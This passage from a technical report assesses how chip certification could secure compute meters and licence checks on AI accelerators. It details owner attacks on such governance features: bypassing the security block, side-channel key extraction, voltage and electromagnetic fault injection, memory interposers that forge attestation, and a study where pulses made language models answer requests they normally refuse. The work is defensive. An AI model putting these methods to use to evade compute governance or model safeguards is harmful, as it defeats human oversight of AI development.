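New hardware would also take years to have an effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add a governance block to their leading accelerators, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Updating the firmware of existing security processors would be much faster, but those processors were not designed to withstand attacks by an owner with a laboratory.

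### What the certificate would leave out

A small certified block could protect an accelerator's keys, check that its firmware is genuine, keep a running total that can only increase, and verify a licence. A working meter or licence also needs circuits elsewhere on the chip.

| Step | Where it happens | What the owner could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Count the operations | among the arithmetic circuits | make the counter miss or forget some |
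| Report the count | wires across the die | substitute a lower number |
| Update the total, check the licence, sign a report | certified block | keys, firmware or stored total |
| Allow the chip to continue | wires across the die | hold the signal at "continue" |
| Slow or stop the chip | clock, power or arithmetic circuits | disable the slowing circuit |

Only the middle row would be inside the boundary. A flawless block could still sign a false report, because it would sign whatever number it received. Even the licence check might depend on time data from outside the boundary. The SPU300 has its own timers but also receives time data from the phone processor's power manager, which is outside the target. If a licence had an expiry date, the accelerator's owner would have a reason to attack the source of the time data.

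The phone precedent is weaker for accelerators than it first appears. A thief who disconnects a phone's security block gains nothing, because the payment keys are inside it and payments stop working. Everything the SPU300 is meant to protect under its security target is either inside the block or under its control. An accelerator's owner, however, does not need the block's secrets if the arithmetic circuits will run without them. Disconnecting the block could then succeed completely without making the certificate inaccurate.

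The smartcard table can show the size of the gap. Suppose a laser could make the slowing circuit misread the block's answer, with the same effort as ENISA's attack on a bare die. The accelerator would be open to an 18-point attack although the block beside it resists everything below 31. Rewiring the "continue" signal with a high-end ion beam would be harder. If both attackers were experts, and the work took more than a month the first time and less than a week after that, it would score 5 + 5 + 5 for identification and 4 + 4 + 6 for exploitation. The total of 29 is still 2 points short of High. (Both scores are illustrations.)

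Designers can make the uncertified part a less attractive target in several ways. The simplest governance meter would reuse the performance counters that accelerators already have, but Ansari considers this the weakest option against a hostile owner. Those counters are meant for debugging, and firmware can access them.

James Petrie has proposed spreading the enforcement across the chip. Each of about 10,000 tiny blocks would independently check licences and control one piece of essential logic. At roughly 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would together take up less than 1% of an H100. Cutting a single wire would no longer be enough to get full performance, because an owner would have to defeat thousands of blocks in every chip. Ansari objects that the blocks would be exposed all over the die, with no single boundary to protect. They would also share one design, so a disturbance that defeated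 one might defeat many at once. The protection profile assumes a block in one piece and leaves the developer to work out additional requirements for a scattered one.

Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the governance processor on a path that the accelerator's data has to take, such as in the network controller that links it to other accelerators. If that processor also held the encryption keys for the network, bypassing it would cut the accelerator off. The owner would be left with separate machines, which are of little use for training a large model. Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much this design would slow the system down.

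The governance processor could also check the counts it receives. It might repeat a small sample of the calculations, or compare the counts with power use and network traffic, so that the owner would have to falsify all of them consistently. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it enough computing power to check one of the 192 main computing units they attribute to a Blackwell chip, the generation that includes the B300. If power scaled in proportion, that would take about 7 of the B300's 1,400 watts, more than twenty times what a smartcard is allowed to draw. Evaluating a processor that size would be a much larger job than evaluating a phone's security block.

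There is still a good argument for certifying the small block. Someone who extracted a signing key could forge reports without touching the accelerators, and a flaw in the firmware checks might let one piece of software unlock a whole fleet. Certification makes both much less likely. The remaining attacks mostly require physical work on individual chips, which an owner with 5,000 accelerators would have to repeat thousands of times. Petrie and Aarne think tampering on that scale would be hard to hide from random inspections. An owner who didn't mind being caught would only have to consider the cost, which may be acceptable for a chip worth $30,000.

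A manufacturer could instead extend the target to include the counters, the slowing circuit and the wires between them. The profile's rule on dependencies already allows this, and the laboratory would then have to score attacks on the whole chain. But those circuits are spread over two of the largest dies that anyone can make, and they change with every generation. The target would be smaller if the chip counted work at a few points that all of it must pass through, rather than in every arithmetic unit. The manufacturer would have to plan for this from the start of the design, years before a laboratory received its first sample.

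## Side-channel measurements on graphics processors

The laboratory will have to look for side channels whether a manufacturer certifies a small security block or a larger part of the accelerator. A smartcard draws so little power that small changes are fairly easy to detect. A one-milliwatt change in one corner of a B300, which can draw 1,400 watts, may be much harder to detect.

Researchers have nevertheless been extracting secrets from graphics processors since 2015. These are the main experiments in order of publication:

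| Device | Rated power | Measuring point | Recordings | What they recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Tesla card (2015) | about 240 W | power supply to the card | 160,000 | an AES key |
| Jetson Nano (2023) | 10 W | beside capacitors near the chip | up to 20 million | 9,564 network parameters |
| Jetson Orin Nano (2023) | 15 W | beside capacitors near the chip | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | 316 network parameters |
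| Jetson Orin Nano (2026) | 15 W | above the bare chip | 10,000 in the best case | 288 network weights |
| GeForce RTX 4090 (2026) | 450 W | one metre away, through glass | 2 million | a few single weights, not all exactly |
| H200 NVL (2026) | 600 W | around the supply cable | 930 | the type of workload |

The power figures are maximum ratings, and the Tesla's is typical of such cards at the time. A chip running a small test program draws less.

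### From an AES key to network weights

Tesla cards were Nvidia's processors for scientific computing and the forerunners of its AI accelerators. In 2015 Luo and colleagues ran AES encryption on the main cores of a Tesla card, recorded its power use, and applied the correlation method that attackers use on smartcards. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) reports that they made 160,000 recordings. From these they recovered every byte of the key for the last round of AES, which an attacker can use to calculate the original key. The many calculations running in parallel made the recordings noisy. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team removed other sources of noise, such as the fan, and took more recordings.

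A smartcard evaluation may require more than five million recordings, about thirty times as many as the attack on the Tesla, although the card draws less than a hundredth of the power. Much of the difference comes from masking and other defences, which the AES program on the Tesla did not have. The Tesla's high power consumption protected the program less than those defences would have.

Researchers next targeted neural networks. A network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, which can be a valuable trade secret, and adds the products. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) extracted weights from two Nvidia Jetson modules, small computers for products such as cameras and drones. The chip adds the products in stages, and each running total depends on only one or a few unknown weights, so an attacker can guess the weights one at a time, much like the bytes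 of an AES key.

The team took off the heatsinks, cooled the chips with a fan and placed an electromagnetic probe between capacitors in the power circuit. Recording took ten days for the Jetson Nano and one day for the Orin Nano. Lining up the recordings took another day or two, because the calculations did not always start at the same moment. After that, each weight took five or six minutes of computing.

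At six minutes per weight, extracting a million weights would take more than 11 years on one computer, and the network in the experiment had several million. The work divides easily among many computers, and Horvath and colleagues thought a company or state with enough money could extract the whole network, but they extracted parameters only from the first one or two layers. Computing time would be much less of an obstacle to extracting an AES key, which has just 16 bytes.

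Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access to the devices. An accelerator's owner already has that access.

Three years later, *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) described an attack on the Orin Nano's tensor cores, the specialised matrix units that perform most of the computation in modern AI. These units use the same weight with 16 different inputs at once. The earlier attack had predicted the power use of one such calculation and treated the rest as noise. Parallel calculations hide a weight only if they don't use it, so the new attack added up the predictions for all 16. In some cases it also combined several moments when the chip used the same weight. The paper gives both 100,000 and 300,000 recordings as its average without combining moments, and about 10,000 for its best result with both methods.

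The same paper also describes a test on a much larger chip, the RTX 4090 graphics card, running a language model with a billion parameters. Horvath and colleagues measured from a distance, partly because a card without its heatsink might overheat and shut down. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for a third. They describe exploiting this leak as "not yet practical".

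Coarser information, such as a neural network's structure, is easier to obtain than its weights. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) worked out the structure of networks running on five models of consumer graphics card from up to six metres away. They identified the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy, but did not attempt to recover the weights.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured an Nvidia H200, a data-centre accelerator, by clamping a current probe around its supply cable. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished between training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. They aimed to let an inspector check what an accelerator is doing without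 trusting its owner.

Measuring at the cable is still far from recovering an encryption key. Almost all of the signal was at frequencies below 20,000 cycles a second, and the method worked nearly as well after the researchers discarded more than 99% of the readings. One cycle at that frequency lasts 50 microseconds, during which a chip running at 1.5 gigahertz completes 75,000 clock cycles. Cable measurements work well for detecting when a training program pauses its heavy arithmetic to update the model's weights, but they are probably poorly suited to detecting one step of an encryption, for which a laboratory would have to measure much closer to the circuit.

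### How many recordings an attack needs

In the correlation method, the attacker's success depends on ρ, the correlation between the measurements and the predictions for the correct guess. The textbook *Power Analysis Attacks* has a section on assessing the number of recordings needed. The standard formula is:

*n* = 3 + 8 × (*z* / ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)))²

Here *n* is the number of recordings, and *z* depends on how certain the attacker wants to be. With *z* set to 3.72, a particular wrong guess has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of fitting better than the right one.

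For a correlation of 0.1, the logarithm is 0.2007:

*n* = 3 + 8 × (3.72 / 0.2007)² ≈ 2,750

For a correlation of 0.01, the logarithm is 0.0200:

*n* = 3 + 8 × (3.72 / 0.0200)² ≈ 277,000

A correlation ten times weaker needs about a hundred times as many recordings, because halving the random error by averaging takes four times as many. For small correlations, the logarithm in the formula is almost exactly 2ρ, so the formula reduces to roughly 28/ρ².

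An attacker can subtract any constant part of the signal, so only the random variation in the 1,400 watts interferes with the attack. Suppose a probe picks up 100 similar circuits, only one of which handles the secret. If the circuits work on unrelated data, their variations partly cancel out, and the total variation is only ten times that of a single circuit. The correlation then falls to about a tenth, and the attacker needs about a hundred times as many recordings. The number of recordings needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of unrelated circuits within the probe's range.

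A larger chip has more such circuits, but a small probe doesn't pick up all of them. The Jetson Nano has one streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's main computing unit, while the Orin Nano has eight and the H200 has 132. For data-centre chips, Horvath and colleagues suggest scanning each unit separately and, if a neural network occupies all of them, using several probes at once. Each additional unit would add scanning time or equipment, but this approach would avoid picking up noise from the whole chip at once.

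More parallel work does not always mean more noise. When the team gave the Orin Nano 16 inputs at a time instead of one, the number of parallel tasks rose fourteenfold, but the number of recordings needed rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000, because the small chip had to process most of the tasks one after another.

### A hundred times longer, a few points more

The Jetson Nano attack needed up to 20 million recordings in ten days, or about 23 a second. The illustrative table below uses this rate in the formula and shows the points the smartcard method gives for elapsed time. It includes only recording time, on the assumption that recording takes equally long in both phases.

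| Correlation | Recordings | Recording time | Points for time, both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,750 | 2 minutes | 0 |
| 0.01 | 277,000 | 3.3 hours | 4 |
| 0.001 | 28 million | 14 days | 9 |
| 0.0001 | 2.8 billion | 3.8 years | 16, or "not practical" |

The first and second hundredfold increases add only 4 and 5 points. The third adds 7, or takes the attack past the limit of three to five years that ENISA suggests for a practical attack. The rating also depends on how fast the chip can repeat the secret operation. At a thousand times a second, the attack in the last row would take 32 days instead of 3.8 years and would score 13 points.

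Still, a few points would be enough to pass the chip in Thiebeauld's AES example, which scored 26 with under a month for identification and under a day for exploitation. Suppose setting up the attack takes three weeks and recording takes six hours, and then noise from neighbouring circuits makes the recording a hundred times longer, or 25 days. Identification now takes over a month, which adds 2 points, and exploitation takes almost a month, which adds 3. The total rises to 31, exactly the pass mark at AVA_VAN.5. (This too is an illustration.)

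The circuit that handles the key has not changed in this example. If the attacker could switch off the neighbouring circuits, the score would drop back to 26 and the product would fail.

### The security block and its noisy neighbours

All of these experiments measured work in the main compute array. This includes the AES experiment, because Luo's encryption program ran on the Tesla's ordinary cores. A governance feature's keys would more likely be in a separate security block, which is small and does one thing at a time, so their leakage could be much easier to isolate.

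As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the key changes the block's power use by about one milliwatt, and the attacker measures the supply to the whole chip. If the power use of the rest of the chip varies randomly by ten watts under full load, the correlation is about 0.0001 and the attack needs 2.8 billion recordings. If it varies by only ten milliwatts when idle, the correlation is about 0.1 and the attack needs 2,750 recordings.

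The owner decides what the accelerator computes, so the owner can usually choose the second case. An evaluation that tested the block only with the array at full load would overstate the block's resistance, because the owner can turn off the array's noise. Manufacturers could prevent this by making the array do meaningless calculations whenever the block uses a key, which would take a little extra energy. The owner would then have to measure closer to the block.

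A separate power supply would make the security block less dependent on voltages the owner can manipulate through the rest of the chip. But if the supply line came out of the package, the owner could measure the block's power there with much less interference from the array, even under full load. A voltage regulator on the chip would make this harder, though a probe above the block might still pick up its electromagnetic signal. None of the experiments above tested a security block on an accelerator, so the real correlation could be far from either figure.

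A governance feature could also limit how often it signs, a defence that a bank card can't use as freely. A meter might need to sign only one report an hour. If the block enforced that limit, an attack needing 277,000 recordings would take 32 years. The limit would have to persist through a restart, or the owner could get another signature by switching the chip off and on.

Neither noise from the array nor a limit on signatures would reliably stop an attack like EUCLEAK, which needs a good recording of only one signature. It can't average out noise over many recordings, so it needs a much clearer signal. But even at one signature an hour, an owner could in just over eight days make as many recordings as Roche did, so the block would still need constant-time calculations.

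### Preparing an accelerator for measurement

The laboratory would first need to get a probe under the cooling. A fan was enough to cool the 10- and 15-watt Jetsons, but a fully loaded B300 would need something like a cooling plate with an opening for the probe. An owner with a good workshop could build one too, so testing with such a plate is more realistic than measuring only from outside the server, which would make the attack look harder than it is.

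Finding the right spot to measure could take a long time. One leakage test on the Jetson Nano used about 30,000 recordings, which take 22 minutes at 23 a second. Repeating the test at every square millimetre of a B300's processor dies would take 24 days, compared with an hour and a half for a smartcard chip of four square millimetres. An infrared camera can narrow the search, and *Kraken* used one for this purpose. An attacker without the laboratory's design documents may have to search for longer, but only once for each chip model.

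Quiet workloads would leave the array idle while the security block works. This is realistic for a governance key if the owner can make the block use the key while the array is idle, for example during start-up. It would be less realistic for a secret that exists only while the array is busy, such as the weights of a large model in use.

A test mode could signal to the measuring equipment exactly when the secret operation begins and repeat the operation on command. This is convenient but usually unrealistic, because a finished product shouldn't do either. Balasch, Gierlichs and colleagues (2015) successfully attacked a processor that ran a full operating system at around a gigahertz. They found the attack surprisingly easy, but had difficulty starting the recordings at the right moment and aligning them. A laboratory that skipped this work by using a test mode would have to estimate how long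 it would take an attacker.

How easily an attacker can get open samples with known secrets depends on the part of the chip. The compute array requires no special sample, because anyone can buy the same graphics card and load their own weights, as the Jetson researchers did to learn how the chip leaks. The keys in a security block are normally set at the factory, so only the manufacturer can supply a copy with known keys. Testing with such a copy is therefore less realistic, unless a related product lets users load their own keys. Owning thousands of accelerators would not help if each had a different, unknown key.

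With an open sample, the laboratory could test more quickly for a leak by comparing recordings made with one fixed key against recordings made with random keys. Any consistent difference would mean that the key affects the signal. Detecting a leak would not be enough for a score, because the table rates complete attacks. In the RTX 4090 experiment, 300,000 recordings were enough to detect that a weight affected the signal, but two million did not identify every target weight correctly, even when its neighbours were known. After three person-months on an accelerator, a laboratory could likewise know that the chip leaks but have to extrapolate how long an owner would need to extract the key.

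## Fault injection on server processors and AI chips

A busy compute array can hide the signal from an accelerator's security block but doesn't stop an attacker from disturbing the block. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren and Krachenfels of the Technical University of Berlin took control of the security processor inside AMD's server chips by disturbing its power supply. The two main pieces of equipment cost about $42.

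### A $42 attack on AMD's Secure Processor

AMD's Epyc server processors contain a small separate core, the AMD Secure Processor, which checks the signatures on the chip's firmware at start-up. It also manages Secure Encrypted Virtualization, which encrypts the memory of each cloud customer's virtual machine so that the customer doesn't have to trust the cloud company's staff. The core guards the encryption keys and signs reports to show customers that their software is running on a genuine, protected AMD chip.

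The researchers briefly lowered the core's supply voltage while it checked a public key stored outside the chip. When this worked, the core accepted their own key and ran any firmware they had signed with it. AMD cannot update the code that makes this check because it is in read-only memory.

The attack worked on all three generations of Epyc processor then on sale with this feature. After tuning, only 0.13% to 0.20% of attempts succeeded, but the researchers could make about 1,100 attempts an hour. They report average waits for a success of 13.5 minutes on the oldest generation and 46.5 minutes on the newest. The success rates imply waits of 27 and 41 minutes instead. Tuning took less than a day for each processor.

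An attacker who controlled the core could read a customer's encrypted memory. The researchers also extracted the keys that the chips use to sign their reports. In the newest generation, AMD had tied these keys to firmware versions, so an update would make a stolen key useless. The researchers extracted the underlying secret and could calculate the key for every version.

AMD acknowledged the findings to the researchers but gave them no official statement. It told the press that the attack had little practical importance because it required physical access to a server, according to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*. Buhren replied that nobody had to tamper with machines in the data centre (Windows Central's *AMD and researchers spar over shocking attack's real-world dangers*). An attacker could buy an Epyc processor, extract its key at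 home and use it to sign false reports. AMD's reply is also hard to reconcile with its own 2016 description of the feature, in which it promised protection even from a malicious administrator at a cloud data centre. The reply would not hold for a governance feature, because the most likely attacker owns the data centre and already has physical access to the servers.

### Sixteen to twenty-two points

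The two estimates below apply the smartcard table to the AMD attack. Both are illustrations.

| Points (identification + exploitation) | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 + 3 | 5 + 3 |
| Expertise | 5 + 2 | 7 + 4 |
| Knowledge | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Samples | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Package preparation | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 |
| Open samples | 0 | 0 |
| Subtotals | 9 + 7 | 13 + 9 |
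| **Total** | **16, Basic** | **22, Enhanced-Basic** |

Buhren and Krachenfels don't say how long the whole project took, so the low estimate assumes less than a month and the high estimate more than a month. The low estimate assumes that one expert worked out the attack and that a proficient person could repeat it. The high estimate assumes that working it out took experts in both fault injection and reverse engineering, and that repeating it would take another expert. Both estimates allow up to a day to repeat the attack, including tuning, and assume that fewer than ten processors were enough. The researchers used public documents and their own analysis, so the attack earns no points for knowledge. They left the package closed, and ENISA lists equipment for electrical glitches as standard.

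Even the high estimate is 9 points below the threshold for a High rating. AMD rates the three processors at 120 to 180 watts, several hundred times the power of a smartcard, but this higher power did not visibly protect the security core.

The total could be lower still if the attacker only wants to forge reports. Each AMD chip has its own key, but one stolen key is enough to deceive a customer who accepts a report from any genuine chip. If a laboratory treated this as equivalent to a shared master key, it would exclude the exploitation points and count only the 9 or 13 identification points, which are too few for any rating.

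A regulator could prevent this by registering every accelerator and expecting a separate report from each. The owner would then have to attack every chip whose reports it wanted to forge. The extra work might not deter the owner, because at five hours per chip, ten set-ups running day and night could attack 5,000 chips in about 15 weeks.

### How a fault happens

Between two ticks of a chip's clock, signals have to pass through a chain of logic gates and settle before the chip stores the result:

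*t*(gates) + *t*(settling) < *t*(clock)

At two gigahertz, clock ticks are 0.5 nanoseconds apart. If the slowest chain of gates needs 0.45 nanoseconds, a slowdown of about 11% uses up the margin, and the chip may then store a wrong value. Lowering the voltage can cause this by slowing the gates. A clock fault can cause the same error by making one tick arrive before the chain has finished. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) describes both effects in AI accelerators.

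The other two methods, electromagnetic pulses and lasers, don't need access to the chip's supply or clock lines. A pulse through a small coil induces currents in the chip's wiring without contact (*The Weight of a Bit*, 2026). A laser releases electric charge inside the silicon, which can switch a transistor or flip a stored bit.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Main obstacle on an accelerator | What may help the attacker |
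|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | a supply line within reach | large currents and capacitors | a separate, smaller supply for the security block |
| Clock | influence over the clock | the chip makes its fast clocks internally | firmware that can change clock settings |
| Electromagnetic | a coil close to the circuit | the cooling plate and any lid | little risk of damaging the chip |
| Laser | visible silicon | cooling, and very small transistors | a face-down die with its back exposed |

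Capacitors in and around an accelerator's package store charge to keep the voltage steady. If their total capacitance were one millifarad (an invented but plausible figure), an attacker would have to draw 1,000 amperes from them to lower the voltage by 0.1 volts within 0.1 microseconds. On a chip with a millionth of that capacitance, closer to a smartcard's, one milliampere would be enough.

The Berlin researchers avoided this problem by making the server's own regulator drop the voltage. The Secure Processor also had a separate supply from the main cores. A similar supply for an accelerator's security block, if routed outside the package, would be easier to disturb than one carrying well over a thousand amperes.

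Moving the regulator into the package would make that supply harder for an attacker to reach. Buhren and Krachenfels warn that even a regulator built into the chip would not be a complete solution, because electromagnetic fault injection would still work. They also doubt that authenticating commands to an external regulator would help, since an attacker could replace the regulator.

Clock faults look less promising, as long as the owner can't change the security block's clock through software. Software control of voltage creates a similar risk. Before the AMD study, several groups had caused faults in Intel's protected enclaves using only the software interface that adjusts the processor's voltage. That kind of attack needs no fault-injection hardware, so an accelerator's security block shouldn't accept unsafe clock or voltage settings from firmware that the owner controls.

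To inject electromagnetic or laser faults, the attacker has to remove the cooling plate and any lid. Keysight, which sells fault-injection tools, describes electromagnetic faults in *Future of Fault Injection* as much safer for the chip than laser faults, though not always effective. The lower risk of damage would matter to an owner who wants a $30,000 accelerator to still work after the attack. A laser spot would cover many of a B300's tiny transistors, so it might upset several neighbouring circuits at once. Designers who duplicate a security check should therefore place the two copies well apart.

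An attack during start-up, while the compute array is idle, avoids most of the cooling problem. Start-up is also highly repeatable, which makes the fault easier to time. The AMD attack targeted one of the first checks after power-on, and the researchers reset the chip after each failed attempt.

A laboratory faces the same obstacles and has fewer chips to spare, but it has the design documents. Testing every square millimetre of a B300's processor dies with an electromagnetic coil, at 100 moments and five strengths, with ten attempts at each combination, would take 8 million attempts. At the AMD study's pace of one attempt every 3.14 seconds, that would take 291 days. If the documents show that the security block occupies only four square millimetres, the search would take about 17 hours.

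The developer could also supply a sample that doesn't vary its voltage and clock speed, which makes the timing more predictable. ENISA counts this as an open sample.

### Faults in AI chips

Researchers have begun to use the same tools on AI chips, mostly small ones. ICMC's *From Glitches to Leaks* (2026), an April talk at the International Cryptographic Module Conference, described tests on a commercial neural processing unit, a chip that runs neural networks in devices such as cameras. Faults made the chip report objects that weren't there and miss real ones, with high confidence, while the device otherwise worked normally. The researchers used electromagnetic measurements to distinguish the phases of the calculation and aim the faults, and ran thousands of trials. They called for a structured framework for testing AI chips. In a July webinar, Keysight presented what appears to be related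 work, which it described as preliminary (Infosec Conferences' *Attacking AI with Fault Injection, Advancing FI with AI Assistance* (2026)).

These results show that a fault can corrupt an AI chip's output without causing a crash or an alarm. That would be a serious problem for a camera, but it could also protect a governance feature, because an owner who disturbed a whole accelerator to disrupt its meter might ruin the model it was training. The owner therefore needs to disrupt the meter without affecting the arithmetic, or to complete the attack before training starts.

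*FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) tested electromagnetic pulses on two Nvidia Jetson modules, including the AGX Thor, whose graphics processor belongs to the same Blackwell generation as the B300. The pulses often made language models answer requests they would normally refuse. The Thor overheated easily with its cooling enclosure removed, so the researchers had to pause whenever it reached 90 °C. They attribute the attack's lower precision on the Thor than on the smaller module partly to poor cooling, which made the Thor's speed vary. They mostly used laboratory equipment, but a set-up costing less than $1,000 also caused faults on the smaller module. ENISA lists electromagnetic workstations as specialized, although a $1,000 tool would be standard under its price limits. Rating the equipment as specialized rather than standard adds 4 points over the two phases.

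Recent attacks on larger cards use software instead of physical tools. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards with error correction turned off. With error correction on, an RTX A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and the paper shows that an ordinary user could still gain full control of the system.

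These cards use a different type of memory from the B300's, so the result may not carry over. *GPUBreach* (2026) notes that Nvidia's security notice suggests Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected. However, an accelerator's owner already fully controls the system, so they would benefit only if flipped bits could change a licence or usage total. The attack also leaves traces. After 512 uncorrectable errors, which would take three weeks at one error an hour, the card reports a fault that qualifies it for replacement.

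Apparently, nobody has published a physical fault attack on a data-centre GPU. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues) found no comprehensive, standardised platform for assessing AI chips' security, and notes that penetration testing depends heavily on the testers' expertise. The lack of published attacks is therefore weak evidence that accelerators resist them.

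### What counts as success

A smartcard laboratory usually looks for a fault that reveals a key or makes the chip skip a check. The success of an attack on a governance feature also depends on how long the attack's effect lasts.

| Function | What the fault must do | How long one success lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | reveal the key | as long as others trust the key |
| Firmware check | accept altered firmware | until the next restart |
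| Licence check | accept a false or expired licence | until the next check |
| Live usage count | miss some of the work | for that count only |
| Stored usage total | return to an earlier value | permanently, for the erased use |
| Slowing circuit | stay off | until the next order to slow down |

The AMD attack's success rate would be high enough to defeat some of these functions but nearly useless against others. If a licence check allowed a new attempt every few seconds, an attack that succeeds 0.13% of the time would defeat it in less than an hour on average. If a meter recorded each hour's use separately and gave the owner one chance to disturb each record, the same attack would hide only about 11 hours of use a year.

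The stored total is a better target. ENISA's list of fault attacks includes attacks on counters that should only increase. Disturbing an update can leave the new value poorly stored, which may let the attacker roll the counter back. One success could erase the record of a long period of use, so this is the closest match in the smartcard rules to an attack on a meter.

Some smartcard attack-rating rules would need rethinking for AI accelerators. ENISA says that errors in the data a chip sends out are easy to cause but generally useless to an attacker, because they don't affect the security-sensitive operation. On an accelerator, however, the message from the compute array to the security block may contain the usage count. If the block can't detect changes to that message, corrupting it could be enough for an attack to succeed.

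Most faults that affect a smartcard only stop it from working, which doesn't help the attacker. But if an accelerator kept computing after its security block crashed, a crash would be enough, and an owner attacking the chip would not need to inject faults precisely. The compute array should therefore stop unless it regularly receives fresh permission from the block.

Small design choices can decide whether a fault helps the owner. On the Jetson modules, memory encryption turns even a single flipped bit into at least 16 random bytes. Suppose an accelerator kept a 64-bit usage total in memory encrypted this way, without an integrity check. If the true total were one million, a random replacement would almost certainly be far higher, which would hurt the owner. If the memory held the remaining allowance instead, the same fault would give the owner practically unlimited use.

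The security target would have to set a limit on error before testing begins, for example that no attack may hide more than 5% of a month's use. Without a limit, one laboratory could fail a meter for a single missed count, and another could pass it because the missing amount was trivial.

Designers can also make failed attempts more expensive. Smartcards commonly have voltage monitors, and Buhren and Krachenfels cite an Nvidia patent for circuits on separate power supplies that monitor one another, though they caution that some disturbances might still go undetected. Suppose a monitor caught 10% of attempts and permanently disabled the chip each time. At a success rate of 0.13%, the owner would ruin about 78 accelerators, costing $2.3 million, for each one unlocked. The smartcard table would add only 4 points for the extra samples used in the exploitation phase.

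Such a harsh response would be risky for honest owners, because normal changes in an accelerator's workload also make its voltage dip and could cause a false alarm. A delay would be safer. If the block imposed an hour's wait after each failed start, and the wait continued through a power cut, the roughly 776 attempts needed on AMD's newest generation would take 32 days instead of 41 minutes. That would raise the exploitation score for time from 3 points to 8, while a false alarm would delay an honest owner by an hour.

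## Stacked memory inside the package and memory modules outside it

An attacker who can't reach a secret inside the processor may be able to intercept it on its way to memory. In an AI server, the host processor, a general-purpose chip that manages the accelerators, stores data in modules that plug into the motherboard. An accelerator stores its data in HBM stacks inside its own package. Researchers have tapped plug-in modules with equipment costing less than $1,000. HBM is much harder to reach, and Nvidia has relied on that difficulty instead of encrypting the data.

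### Three attacks on plug-in memory

Intel and AMD server processors can run a customer's software in a trusted execution environment, where the processor encrypts everything it writes to memory. The processor also signs an attestation, a report that lets the customer check which hardware and software are running. Intel offers SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines. AMD offers SEV-SNP, a later version of the Secure Encrypted Virtualization that the Berlin researchers attacked.

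In 2025, researchers published three attacks that place a small probe board between a memory module and its socket. They call the board an interposer, but it is unrelated to the silicon interposer inside an accelerator package.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Reported cost | under €50 | under $1,000 | under $1,000 |
| What the board does | tampers with traffic | records traffic | records traffic |
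| Protection defeated | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with colleagues in Birmingham and Durham. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap. They slowed the memory traffic so that a logic analyser, which records digital signals, could keep up (Keysight, 2025). According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack took less than 45 minutes and yielded a key for signing forged reports that Intel's own verification software accepted.

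In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They report that earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

That fall in the price of old laboratory equipment lowers the attack's rating by 4 points. With the same assumptions about time and skill as in the estimates for the AMD glitching attack, TEE.fail scores 16 to 22 points on the smartcard table. Equipment costing $170,000 would count as specialized instead of standard and raise the range to 20 to 26. Both ranges are illustrative.

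### How encrypted memory gave away a key

The three protections encrypt memory in a way that always gives the same result for the same data in the same place. In simplified form:

encrypted data = *E*(key, address, data)

An observer can't read the data but can see when a value recurs. This is enough to attack the elliptic-curve signatures that protect attestations. To make a signature, the processor takes a secret random number *k*, splits it into short pieces and uses each piece to select an entry from a table. If each piece has four bits, the table has only 16 entries, and a 256-bit number requires 64 selections. (The piece length is an illustration.)

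Chuang and colleagues worked out what each table entry looked like in encrypted form, then matched the entries against the traffic they recorded during a signature. Each match revealed one piece of *k*. An attacker who knows all of *k* can calculate the private key from a single signature, as Roche did in EUCLEAK.

On AMD's newest processors, the same team extracted keys from a widely used signature program that runs in constant time. Constant-time code would have prevented EUCLEAK, but it doesn't stop an attacker from recognising repeated values in memory. AMD also added a feature that hides the encrypted data from other software on the server, but the probe board bypassed it by reading the wires directly.

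The attack still required control of the server's software, because the probe board could monitor only one memory channel. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX and TDX, each with two channels, so the team modified the operating system to send the data they wanted through the monitored channel. A data centre's owner could do this easily, though an outside thief might struggle.

Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers did not have this weakness. It also protected against altered data and the reuse of old copies, but it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel gave up those protections to support a terabyte on servers. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said it cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update.

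### A genuine GPU report from another computer

TEE.fail also defeated attestation for Nvidia's GPUs without breaking into a GPU. In Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, a GPU signs a report about itself, and the customer relies on the host processor's report to know that the GPU is working inside the same protected system. Once the researchers could forge the host's report, they presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. The customer's checks passed, although the work ran without protection.

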